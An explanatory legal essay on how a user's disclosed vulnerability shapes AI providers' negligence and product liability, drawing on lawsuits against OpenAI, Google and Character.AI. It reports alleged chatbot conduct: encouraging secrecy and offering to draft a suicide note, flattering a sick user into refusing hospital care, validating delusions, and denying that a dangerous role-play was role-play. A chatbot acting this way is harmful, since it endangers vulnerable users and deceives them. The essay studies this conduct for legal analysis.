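# How knowledge of a user's vulnerability changes the legal duty of care of AI providers

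## How negligence and product liability law work

AI providers, the companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT and offer them to the public, face lawsuits from people who say that their products injured them. In the United States, most of these suits rest on negligence law, which deals with careless conduct, and product liability law, which deals with dangerous products. Judges developed both with products such as cars and machinery in mind. Chatbots differ from these products because users may tell them that they have epilepsy or are thinking of suicide. If the chatbot then carries on as before and the user is harmed, a court has to decide how that disclosure affects the provider's liability.

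Suppose a woman tells a chatbot she has photosensitive epilepsy, a condition in which flashing light can set off seizures. Later in the same conversation, she asks for a short animation to open a talk. The chatbot produces one that flashes rapidly, with no warning. She plays it, has a seizure, falls and injures her head, and then sues the company.

Her suit would be a tort claim. A tort is an act or omission that injures someone and for which a court can order a remedy, usually money. The Congressional Research Service, in *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), describes tort law as largely state law, developed mostly by judges, case by case. Her prospects depend partly on where she sues, because courts in California and Texas, for instance, define a defective design differently. Congress can displace state law by statute. According to JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*, Senators Josh Hawley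 and Dick Durbin introduced a bill in 2025, the AI LEAD Act, that would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for the harm they cause. But the Congressional Research Service found in *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) that plaintiffs in the health-related AI lawsuits it surveyed still relied mainly on state law.

### The four elements of negligence

To win a negligence claim, the woman has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. She loses if she fails to prove even one of them.

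A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure someone. It is often easy to establish. A driver owes it to every pedestrian, and California's Civil Code makes reasonable care the default for everyone's activities. The plaintiff in a suit against TikTok and other companies relies on this rule in *Plaintiffs Notice Supplemental Authority*. Making an animation for a customer seems to count as such an activity. Some defendants owe more. A doctor, for example, has to meet the standard that prevails in the medical profession. A chatbot company would object to being compared with a doctor, but the duty of care in the epilepsy case does not depend on that comparison.

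Breach means falling below the standard of care, which is how much care a reasonable person or company would take in the circumstances, including what it knows. The user's disclosure matters most to this part of the claim. A company that supplies a flashing animation to a user with epilepsy might not be careless towards her in particular if it has no idea of her condition, but it has much less of an excuse if it knows. It is harder to say whether the company knows when she typed the information into a computer system and perhaps no employee ever read it. Lawyers distinguish several kinds of knowledge, and much depends on which kind a stored sentence amounts to.

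Causation has two parts. The first is factual cause, which means that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. California courts frame this slightly differently, asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* traces this test to a 1991 decision of the state's supreme court. The second part is proximate cause, which means that the link is direct enough for liability to be fair. It depends heavily on foreseeability, or whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated this kind of harm. A seizure after flashing images is highly foreseeable. Suicide is a harder case because the user's own act comes between the conversation and the death.

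The woman's epilepsy, once disclosed, strengthens her case on breach, but it also lets the company argue that her condition, not its product, caused the harm. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) recounts that defendants in earlier suits over new technologies persuaded courts with similar arguments about plaintiffs' existing propensities. The argument is weak in the epilepsy case because the animation set off the seizure, but it has more force when a user was severely depressed before ever opening the program.

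Damage, the last element, means an injury of a kind that the law compensates, such as a head injury. Distress alone usually does not qualify, and Knox and colleagues count this among the main barriers for users of AI companions. On their account, a person whom a chatbot has made anxious or isolated, but not physically harmed, has only one viable tort claim. That claim requires conduct beyond all decency from a company that "knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe emotional harm", so a user with a purely emotional injury can sue only if the company knew of the risk.

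### Three kinds of defect

Product liability gives the woman a second basis for suing. Its central idea is strict liability, or liability without proof of carelessness. The American Law Institute, a private body whose Restatements summarise the law and often shape it, endorsed the idea in 1965. Its rule, which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints, makes a commercial seller liable for a defective product even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". The vast majority of states adopted the rule. One reason courts give is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss better than the person it injured. Strict liability still requires a defect, and courts recognise three kinds.

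A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from the maker's own design. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a Texas builder blamed such a defect when the rear axle assembly of his nearly new pickup came apart. Ford argued that the assembly failed because he hit two parked cars and a kerb. This kind of defect seldom applies to chatbots, because the company normally supplies the software it intended to.

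A design defect is a flaw in how a product was designed that makes it unreasonably dangerous. Every unit has it, so comparing one with another reveals nothing, and courts need a different test. The leading California decision is the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting lumber on sloping ground with a high-lift loader when the load seemed to tip. He jumped clear, and a falling piece of lumber struck him. His experts said that the loader was unstable and needed stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The maker's experts blamed his inexperience and the slope. The court held that a plaintiff like Barker can prove a design defect in either of two ways:

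- The product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
- The design caused the injury, and the maker fails to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

The second test puts the burden of proof on the maker, because the maker has the technical evidence. The jury may weigh how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had. The woman with epilepsy could argue that nobody expects a tool for making slides to trigger seizures, or that limiting the flash rate would have cost very little.

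Other states are less favorable to plaintiffs. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement, a design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced foreseeable risks and its omission left the product not reasonably safe. Critics object that this appears to require the plaintiff to produce the better design. Texas courts do require proof of a safer alternative.

The third kind is failure to warn, where the maker is liable for not telling users about a danger it knew or should have known about. The woman could argue that the animation, or the program that made it, should have come with a warning about seizures.

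### Judging the conduct and judging the product

In a negligence claim, the jury judges the company's behaviour by what the company knew or should have known, whereas in a strict liability claim over design it judges the product, with hindsight. As the Supreme Court of California explained in *Barker*, a maker that took reasonable precautions may not be liable for negligence but still be strictly liable if the design proves unsafe.

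This means the woman no longer has to show that anyone at the company knew about her epilepsy. But if a limit on flashing is the right design, it is right for every user, including those who never mentioned epilepsy, so her disclosure doesn't help her case. To make it count, she would have to argue that the defect was the system's failure to use what she had told it.

In failure-to-warn claims, the maker's knowledge matters again. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), an electrician named Carl Anderson said that asbestos at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard had ruined his lungs. A majority of the Supreme Court of California held that the makers could defend themselves with evidence that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. Even under strict liability, a maker need only warn of risks that were known, or knowable from the best science available. The majority still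 distinguished this from negligence. If a company's own tests showed no danger, contrary to the rest of the scientific community, it might reasonably decide not to warn and so avoid liability in negligence, but it would be strictly liable for omitting a danger that other scientists knew about. Justice Mosk, writing separately, thought the distinction often made little difference in practice, since under either theory the plaintiff recovers only if the maker actually or constructively knew of the risk.

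Mosk's point is strong where warnings are concerned, but the knowledge at issue in *Anderson* is about a product. The company can learn this kind of fact, such as that flashing images can cause seizures, from a medical journal. Knowing that this particular woman has epilepsy is knowledge about a customer. The older cases rarely had to separate the two. In a 1969 decision about weedkiller, which the *Anderson* majority quoted with approval, a California court refused to make manufacturers warn of "unknown and unknowable allergies, sensitivities and idiosyncrasies". The judges had in mind the limits of science. Unlike a can of weedkiller, a chatbot can also record its user's medical history.

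Plaintiffs can plead both negligence and strict liability, and most do. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, outlines a lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. In strict liability, they allege that ChatGPT fell short of what ordinary consumers expect and that safer designs were feasible. In negligence, they allege that the company gathered extensive data about their son's suicidal thinking while ChatGPT continued to validate it. The company's alleged knowledge of the user is part of the negligence claim, where it is clearly relevant. The negligence claim is also a fallback, because many courts have held that software is not a "product". Some recent decisions go the other way, but relying on strict liability alone would still be a considerable risk.

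### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

In the epilepsy case, the system did something harmful. In a variation of that case, the woman types that she feels a seizure coming on and, in the same message, asks about the wording of a slide. The system answers the question about the slide and does not suggest that she call anyone. The seizure would have happened anyway, so her complaint is that the company failed to help her.

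Common law courts treat this second complaint very differently. In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), the UK Supreme Court distinguished making matters worse from failing to confer a benefit. There is generally no duty to confer a benefit, and protecting someone from injury counts as a benefit. In the textbook example, a passer-by who sees a stranger drowning and walks on is ordinarily not liable, even though he knows the stranger is in danger.

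*Tindall* also shows how much room there is to argue about whether a defendant caused harm or only failed to help. Police attended an accident on black ice and left, and a further fatal accident followed on the same stretch of road. As Deka Chambers recount in *Judgment handed down in Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), the claimant argued that the police had done more than fail to help, because their arrival displaced a Mr Kendall, who had been trying to warn other drivers and would otherwise have continued. The court held that the police owed no duty.

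American courts start from a similar rule but make exceptions for special relationships, such as that between therapist and patient, which create a duty to protect someone from harm the defendant did not cause. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued two sports bodies for failing to protect them. The Supreme Court of California upheld the dismissal of the claim against the United States Olympic Committee because, according to Justia's summary, the athletes had not adequately alleged a special relationship with the committee.

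The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it is hard to apply to chatbots. Because replying is an act, a plaintiff can usually describe a chatbot's reply as a harmful act, while the company can describe the same reply as the absence of a safeguard. If the reply made matters worse, the ordinary duty of care applies, and the user's disclosure of her vulnerability helps determine how much care was due. If the company merely failed to help, the plaintiff must first show why it owed her protection, and the company's knowledge of the danger is usually not enough.

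### The stages of a lawsuit

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff says what happened and what remedy she wants. Complaints against chatbot companies often quote long stretches of conversation. The quotations may be accurate, but the plaintiff's lawyers chose them, and no one has yet tested them as evidence.

The company usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, called a demurrer in California's state courts. It typically argues that the complaint does not state a claim the law recognises. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would entitle the plaintiff to anything. In the epilepsy case, the judge would assume that the woman disclosed her condition and that the animation caused her seizure. If the judge lets the case proceed, the ruling means only that she may have a claim if she can prove those facts. News reports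 often make such rulings sound like findings against the company, but the court has not yet decided what happened.

The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and can question witnesses under oath. This stage matters more than usual in chatbot cases because the company holds most of the evidence of what it knew. For example, its records may show whether an automated system or a person flagged a conversation as showing possible danger, and whether anyone looked at it. After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, by arguing that no factual dispute requires a trial.

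If a case reaches a jury, the plaintiff has to show that her claims are more likely true than not. But the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, according to U.S. Courts. Many settle, and the terms and evidence may stay private. A company could therefore pay a family a large sum without the public learning what was in its records.

The losing side can appeal, and appeals courts mostly review the law that the trial judge applied. Barker's jury found for the loader's maker by ten votes to two, and Ledesma's found against Ford by eleven to one. Each state's supreme court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had given the jury a wrong definition of a defect. A state supreme court's rulings bind the state's trial courts, but a trial judge's decision on a motion to dismiss doesn't bind any other judge. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service described the lawsuits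 over health-related AI, including those over chatbots that play fictional characters, as generally in their early phases, with no findings on the merits.

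## What the lawsuits say chatbot companies were told

In the epilepsy example, the woman typed her condition into the chat. In the actual lawsuits, some plaintiffs also allege that the company's own software flagged the danger, and one alleges that she reported it to the company herself. How the information arrived matters because it affects who received it. A message typed to ChatGPT may never reach a person, whereas someone presumably reads a report of abuse.

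These accounts come mostly from complaints, and a small group of lawyers wrote most of them. Edelson PC represents the plaintiffs in the Raine, Gavalas and Doe cases. Two other firms, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, brought many of the rest. These two firms wrote that ChatGPT's memory "stockpiled intimate personal details" in the petition that led to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order joining twelve suits. The same phrase appears in the Raine family's complaint, whose original version Tech Justice Law helped prepare. Similar claims about ChatGPT's design in several complaints are therefore not independent evidence. The quoted messages are stronger evidence, because OpenAI holds the full conversations and can expose a misquotation.

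### Told by the user

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. In *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, which his parents filed in August 2025 and later amended, they allege that by late autumn he was telling it that he was lonely and anxious and felt nothing about the deaths of his dog and grandmother. He asked whether he had a mental illness, and wrote that when his anxiety was bad, it calmed him to know that he could kill himself. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". Adam died by suicide in April 2025.

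His later messages were more explicit. According to his parents, he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts and named a date on which he meant to die. He wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and suggested that their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him. Five days before his death, it offered to draft a suicide note, and one of its last replies, as his parents quote it, includes the words "I know what you're asking".

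The parents trace these replies to OpenAI's instructions. They allege that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it programmed ChatGPT to refuse outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. It also told the model to "assume best intentions", and the parents argue that ChatGPT therefore treated each new message as innocent, whatever Adam had already disclosed.

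If the parents are right, ChatGPT carried on as before because OpenAI had designed it to. But an instruction to keep talking is not obviously careless. Refusing to talk may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, and OpenAI also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. The parents have a better argument about the combination of these rules, because a system that has to stay in the conversation needs some way to use what the user has already disclosed.

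The Raines are suing in strict liability and in negligence, each over both ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings. They also bring claims for wrongful death, for violations of California's unfair competition law, and for the harm Adam could have sued over had he lived. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It answered that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It has also objected that the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats.

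Zane Shamblin's parents sued OpenAI in the Superior Court of California on 6 November 2025, the same day as six other plaintiffs with the same lawyers. Their negligence claim relies on the data OpenAI allegedly held about his suicidal thinking. They also plead negligence per se, under which a court can treat the breach of a safety statute as carelessness, and cite California's crimes of manslaughter and of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The suicide offence could be difficult to establish because it requires intention, whereas ordinary negligence requires only that OpenAI should have known better. It is unclear whose intention would count when a program wrote the messages.

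In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Character.AI's chatbots play fictional characters, and Garcia alleges that before her 14-year-old son took his own life, he told one of them that he was thinking about suicide.

In *Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, filed in San Francisco in 2026, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, alleges that he told ChatGPT about his diagnosed bowel conditions and uploaded laboratory results and X-rays. In October 2024, when he asked why his thigh kept going numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. He alleges that ChatGPT gave this advice less often as the conversations grew longer. By the following spring, it was writing him treatment plans and recommending doses of supplements.

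In June 2025, Winters began to have severe dizzy spells, one of which made him abandon a sermon. Two days later, stuck on the floor at home, he photographed the distance to his recliner and asked how to get back to it. ChatGPT told him how to move across the room, attributed the spells to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure, and assured him that resting in the recliner was right. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". On 13 July, doctors found massive blood clots in both his lungs and attributed them to his lack of movement.

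OpenAI didn't know about the clots, because nobody did. Winters argues that the symptoms he reported called for urgent medical advice. OpenAI can reply that emergency workers examined him after the sermon and told him he seemed stable, so it is unfair to expect software to have done better. But the emergency workers saw him on only one day, and he kept reporting symptoms to ChatGPT for another five weeks. His doctors later thought that smaller clots might have caused the earlier spells. Hours before the emergency, he also mentioned tenderness in his groin, which ChatGPT described as very likely minor.

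Winters also alleges that ChatGPT had stored "memories" of his religious beliefs and used scripture and the language of ministry in its medical replies. If so, the system could use stored information about him, and it adjusted its tone to his faith while its warnings about his health became rarer.

Two more suits from 2026 involve users with a diagnosis. A California man with bipolar disorder sued in July, and a woman with epilepsy sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT guided her in gradually reducing the dose of her medication. If that is accurate, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it merely failed to help her, since advising someone to take less of a medicine is an act.

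### Flagged by the company's software

Adam Raine's messages also passed through software that OpenAI uses to detect dangerous content. In *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, his parents allege that it analysed every message and image and scored each for the probability that it involved self-harm, violence or sexual content. They give these figures:

- The software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm.
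- It gave 181 of those messages a score above 50%, and 23 a score above 90%.
- The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

ChatGPT's memory also recorded his age and that he had called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". Yet OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him. The parents point out that the company already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted song lyrics, so it knew how to build such a block.

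The totals are weaker evidence than they seem, because slightly more than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or lower. A company that intervened at every such score would probably interrupt many people who were in no danger. The 23 high scores and the rising trend are stronger evidence. However, the parents describe automated scoring, which does not establish that any employee saw the results.

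Scores for single messages could also understate the risk. On the day Adam died, he uploaded a photograph that showed his preparations. The software put its self-harm risk at 0%, although he had been writing about suicide for months. His parents say that OpenAI had the technology to analyse whole conversations, and that such an analysis would have revealed his growing isolation and his timetable. They do not allege that the company ran this analysis on Adam's account and ignored the result.

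They make a related point about testing. OpenAI apparently tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used, by asking it one harmful question at a time, and it scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI tested it in longer exchanges, the score fell to 73.5%. OpenAI published the lower figure in August 2025, four months after Adam's death, so it does not prove what the company knew while he was alive. But it supports an argument that OpenAI should have tested longer exchanges earlier, because people use ChatGPT by having conversations with it.

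Flags matter even more in the suit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Floridian who used Google's chatbot, Gemini. He was going through a divorce, but his family's lawyer says he had no history of mental illness, so he would have had no diagnosis to disclose. He began using Gemini in August 2025 for things like shopping advice and travel. His father alleges that within weeks it was calling him its husband and telling him federal agents were watching him. It then allegedly sent him, armed with knives, to a storage centre near Miami's airport to seize a robot body for it. He died by suicide on 2 October.

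The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* (2026) reports the father's allegation that his son's account was flagged for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks, or about once a day. He alleges that Google never restricted the account, even after his son uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself crying. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* describes the flags as relating to self-harm and violence. But a flag can mark anything from a single word to a clear threat, and the number of flags does not show whether anyone at Google looked at them.

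Google responded that the conversations were fantasy role-play, that Gemini had made clear it was an AI, and that it had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. The referrals help Google show that it took some care, but they also make it harder to argue that nothing in the conversations pointed to a crisis, because something in his messages must have triggered them. OpenAI runs the same risk by arguing that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam Raine to seek help.

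Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reported that the father filed suit on 4 March 2026 in federal court in San Jose. He claims that Gemini is defective and lacks proper warnings, and he also sues for wrongful death and under California's business practices law. According to the Miami Herald, the complaint does not reproduce the full conversations. Google says they were all role-play, and short extracts can't settle whether Gavalas understood them that way. The complaint alleges, however, that he asked Gemini directly whether it was a role-playing experience and that Gemini answered it was not.

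### Told by an outsider

The plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) was not the user, as in the suits over the shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. She alleges that her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, came to believe through months of heavy ChatGPT use that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were after him. When she urged him in July 2025 to see a mental health professional, he answered that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity". After she ended the relationship, he had ChatGPT write dozens of documents in the style of psychological reports, one of which gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

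Doe alleges that OpenAI's automated system had already flagged the user for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and deactivated his account. The next day, a member of the company's safety team reviewed the account, decided the deactivation was a mistake and restored his access without restriction. The account held a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats that named people he was targeting, including Doe.

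This allegation about knowledge goes further than those in the Raine and Gavalas cases, because it involves an employee who opened the account and made a decision about it. But Doe does not have the man's chat logs. She bases her allegations on the documents he sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, the changes she saw in him, and emails with OpenAI on which he copied her. She may therefore have much stronger evidence that OpenAI restored the account than of what the reviewer read.

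Doe herself warned OpenAI on 13 November 2025 in a Notice of Abuse. She identified the man as her ex-boyfriend and stalker and said he was using ChatGPT to produce and circulate the reports. She also said ChatGPT was feeding his delusions and worsening his mental health crisis. As she summarizes it, the notice described harassment and illness but not a plan to attack anyone, and his constant death threats seem to have come later. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action, but she alleges that it never followed up.

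The notice would have seemed more serious to anyone who also knew about the August flag. Even without that knowledge, OpenAI had been told that a delusional man was using ChatGPT to torment a particular woman. That seems reason enough to review his account, where the reviewer would presumably have found the flag. OpenAI could respond that different employees handled the two matters and nobody connected them. A court would then have to decide whether someone should have made the connection.

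Police arrested the man in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts for bomb threats and an armed assault. A court found him unfit for trial and sent him to a mental health facility, but he would soon be free because of a procedural failure by the state. Doe sued on 9 April 2026. She says that by then she had obtained an emergency protective order and had thought of taking her own life.

Besides negligence and product liability, Doe pleads negligent entrustment. This claim applies to someone who supplies a thing to a person likely to use it dangerously, such as an owner who lends a car to a friend he knows is drunk. It suits her allegations because it depends on what the supplier knew about the particular recipient, whereas a claim over ChatGPT's design would concern every user. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she also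 wants punitive damages and a ban on using ChatGPT to write diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people.

In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), she also sought urgent orders that OpenAI block the man's access, make sure he had no new accounts, and notify her if he tried to return. She wanted the company to hand over his chat logs, and to warn the police and other potential victims if it had reason to think he was a threat. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

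A temporary restraining order preserves the existing situation for a few weeks, without deciding whether OpenAI was careless or owed Doe a duty of care. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) raises another difficulty: the man was not a party to the case, so he could not assert his own free speech rights.

The two sides also seem to disagree about when OpenAI found out. According to Bloomberg Law, the company said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. Doe says OpenAI had known since the previous August. Both could be right if "the situation" means the man's coming release. If it means the stalking, OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November.

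### A user with no known history

Mathias Habib was 15 when he died by suicide. His family sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Tech Justice Law, one of the firms acting for them, describes him as a healthy boy with no history of mental health issues. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. His father says there were a few conversations over three months. The firm says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

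The Habibs' lawyers argue that ChatGPT's safeguards are inadequate for teenagers in general, because developing minds are not equipped to handle the chatbot. For this argument, they need to show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, of the risk to young users, but not that it knew anything about Mathias's mental health. The Habibs would have little to rely on if a company had to take care only once a user disclosed an illness.

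Mathias's good health helps his family on causation, because OpenAI cannot easily blame an illness that predated his use of the program, as it can try to do in the Raine case. But it also means that OpenAI had fewer signs of vulnerability to notice. The family may be able to answer that the conversations themselves contained such signs. A boy who starts to agree that death is freedom has revealed something important about himself, even if he never mentions a diagnosis. Much of this argument depends on what Mathias wrote.

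### Where the cases stand

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California granted the petition to coordinate twelve of the suits against OpenAI, including Raine and Shamblin, in one proceeding. It is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. Tech Justice Law expects the Habib case to join it, along with two suits filed at the same time as Habib by users who say ChatGPT made them psychotic.

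Coordination brings cases from different counties before one judge, who can supervise the gathering of evidence and rule once on questions the cases share. The cases are not merged, so each plaintiff still has to prove what happened to them, and the cases can go to separate trials. The petitioners expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and wanted to avoid doing so repeatedly. They also feared that different judges would answer the same new legal questions inconsistently.

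The petition originally covered eight cases, all concerning GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. The cases share the question of what OpenAI knew about the model's general tendencies, but what Adam Raine or Zane Shamblin told the company is specific to each case. The judge could therefore decide whether ChatGPT is a product, which OpenAI disputes, without deciding whether the company should have acted on Adam's messages.

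OpenAI supported coordination. Matthew Raine and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. The Raines had filed ten weeks before the Shamblins, and coordination meant their case would have to wait. Judge Murphy paused all twelve cases until a judge was appointed to run the joint proceeding, and during the pause neither side could pursue a challenge to a complaint. Such a challenge is usually a court's first chance to decide whether a defendant owed a duty, so the order also delayed any ruling on that question. In May 2026, the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* still described the main legal questions as ones the coordinated cases would need to address.

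Other suits are in federal court. In April 2026, the court in one of them, the Lyons case against OpenAI, ruled only that the federal and state cases could proceed at the same time. It did not decide what duty OpenAI owed to anyone.

In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed part of Garcia's lawsuit, which included negligence and strict liability claims, to go forward, and it later declined to let the defendants appeal early, according to the National Law Review. Garcia could then try to prove her allegations, but Character.AI and Google settled with her and several other families in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings contained no admission of liability. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026. Bankruptcy generally halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company, so anyone with an unsettled claim against Character.AI may have to seek payment alongside its other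 creditors.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told the Miami Herald in March 2026 that judges had not yet established what the common law requires of chatbot companies in designing products, warning users or handling troubling conversations. She said a court would eventually have to discuss whether OpenAI and Google have a duty to protect their users.

| Case | What allegedly reached the company | Status |
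|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A 14-year-old told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts | Partly survived a motion to dismiss in 2025; settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* | A 16-year-old disclosed suicidal plans; software flagged 377 messages | In JCCP 5431 |
| Shamblin v. OpenAI | A 23-year-old disclosed suicidal thinking | In JCCP 5431 |
| *Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* | A pastor reported diagnoses, test results and worsening symptoms | Filed in San Francisco in 2026 |
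| Bipolar disorder case | A California man disclosed his condition | Brought in July 2026 |
| Epilepsy case | A woman disclosed her condition | Brought in October 2026 |
| Gavalas v. Google | Software flagged an account 38 times in five weeks | Filed in federal court in March 2026 |
| *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* | Software flagged the user, an employee reviewed his account, and his victim sent a notice | Account locked by court order in April 2026 |
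| Habib v. OpenAI | No known history of mental illness | Filed in October 2026; expected to join JCCP 5431 |

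## When a company counts as knowing something about a user

The complaints against OpenAI and Google all allege that the company knew its user was in danger, but they rely on different kinds of knowledge, some much easier to prove than others. Adam Raine's parents allege that software scored his messages, whereas Doe alleges that an employee opened her stalker's account.

### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and wilful blindness

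Actual knowledge is what the defendant in fact knew. Courts can read the phrase strictly, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee et al. v. Sulyma* (2020). Sulyma, a former Intel employee, sued over how Intel's retirement plans had invested his money. A federal pensions statute gave him three years to sue from the day he had "actual knowledge" of the alleged breach. More than three years before he sued, the plans' administrators had emailed him and posted the details on a website he visited repeatedly. He testified that he didn't remember reading them. The Court held unanimously that a person has actual knowledge of a fact only if he has become aware of it, "however close at hand the fact might be".

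Constructive knowledge is knowledge the law attributes to a defendant because reasonable care would have revealed it. The administrators argued that Sulyma "had" the knowledge as soon as he received the documents, since he could have read them with reasonable effort. The Court replied that this described constructive knowledge, which the statute did not mention.

*Sulyma* interprets one statute and concerns what a man had read, not what a company had stored. But by the same reasoning, a message that sits unread on a server gives nobody actual knowledge. A negligence claim can still succeed, because constructive knowledge is enough. The lack of actual knowledge matters more for punitive damages, which in California usually require conscious disregard of other people's safety, and for claims over purely emotional injury. The Court noted that circumstantial evidence can prove actual knowledge,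 so a plaintiff could use a log showing that someone opened a conversation to challenge a reviewer who claims never to have seen it.

Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true. The best-known American definition comes from a patent dispute about deep fryers, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A* (2011). A Hong Kong company, Pentalpha, bought an SEB fryer made for a foreign market, which therefore carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it had copied SEB's. He did not find SEB's patent. Pentalpha was liable for encouraging others to infringe only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent. The Court held that a jury could find such knowledge because Pentalpha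 had blinded itself. Its test has two parts:

- The defendant must personally believe it highly probable that the fact exists.
- The defendant must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

The Court contrasted this with recklessness, where the defendant knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and with negligence, where the defendant should have known of the risk but did not. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court thought this test was too easy to satisfy, because a person can know of a risk that is not highly probable, and can be indifferent to it without doing anything to stay ignorant.

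The Court took the doctrine of wilful blindness from criminal law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, the Court had never before applied it in a civil patent case. A state court hearing a chatbot case is free to use a different test. Most plaintiffs suing in negligence will not need the doctrine, because it is easier to show that a company should have known something than that it deliberately avoided learning it. The doctrine is useful when a claim requires actual knowledge, because wilful blindness can substitute for that knowledge.

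Suppose reliable software rates some conversations as very likely to involve suicidal planning, and a company forbids its staff to open them. If the company made the rule to avoid finding out, it probably meets both parts of the test. If it has a general policy against employees reading private chats, the second part is much harder to prove, because the policy has another obvious purpose. A company that never builds detection software may be careless, but it does not meet the first part because it has formed no belief about any particular user.

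### Knowing about users and knowing about one user

A restaurant has general knowledge of risk if it knows that some of its customers are allergic to nuts, which is a good reason to label its dishes. It gains particular knowledge only when a customer tells the waiter that she is allergic.

OpenAI has published figures that show its general knowledge of vulnerability among its users. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had roughly 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated.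 The two groups overlap. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can change the figures considerably.

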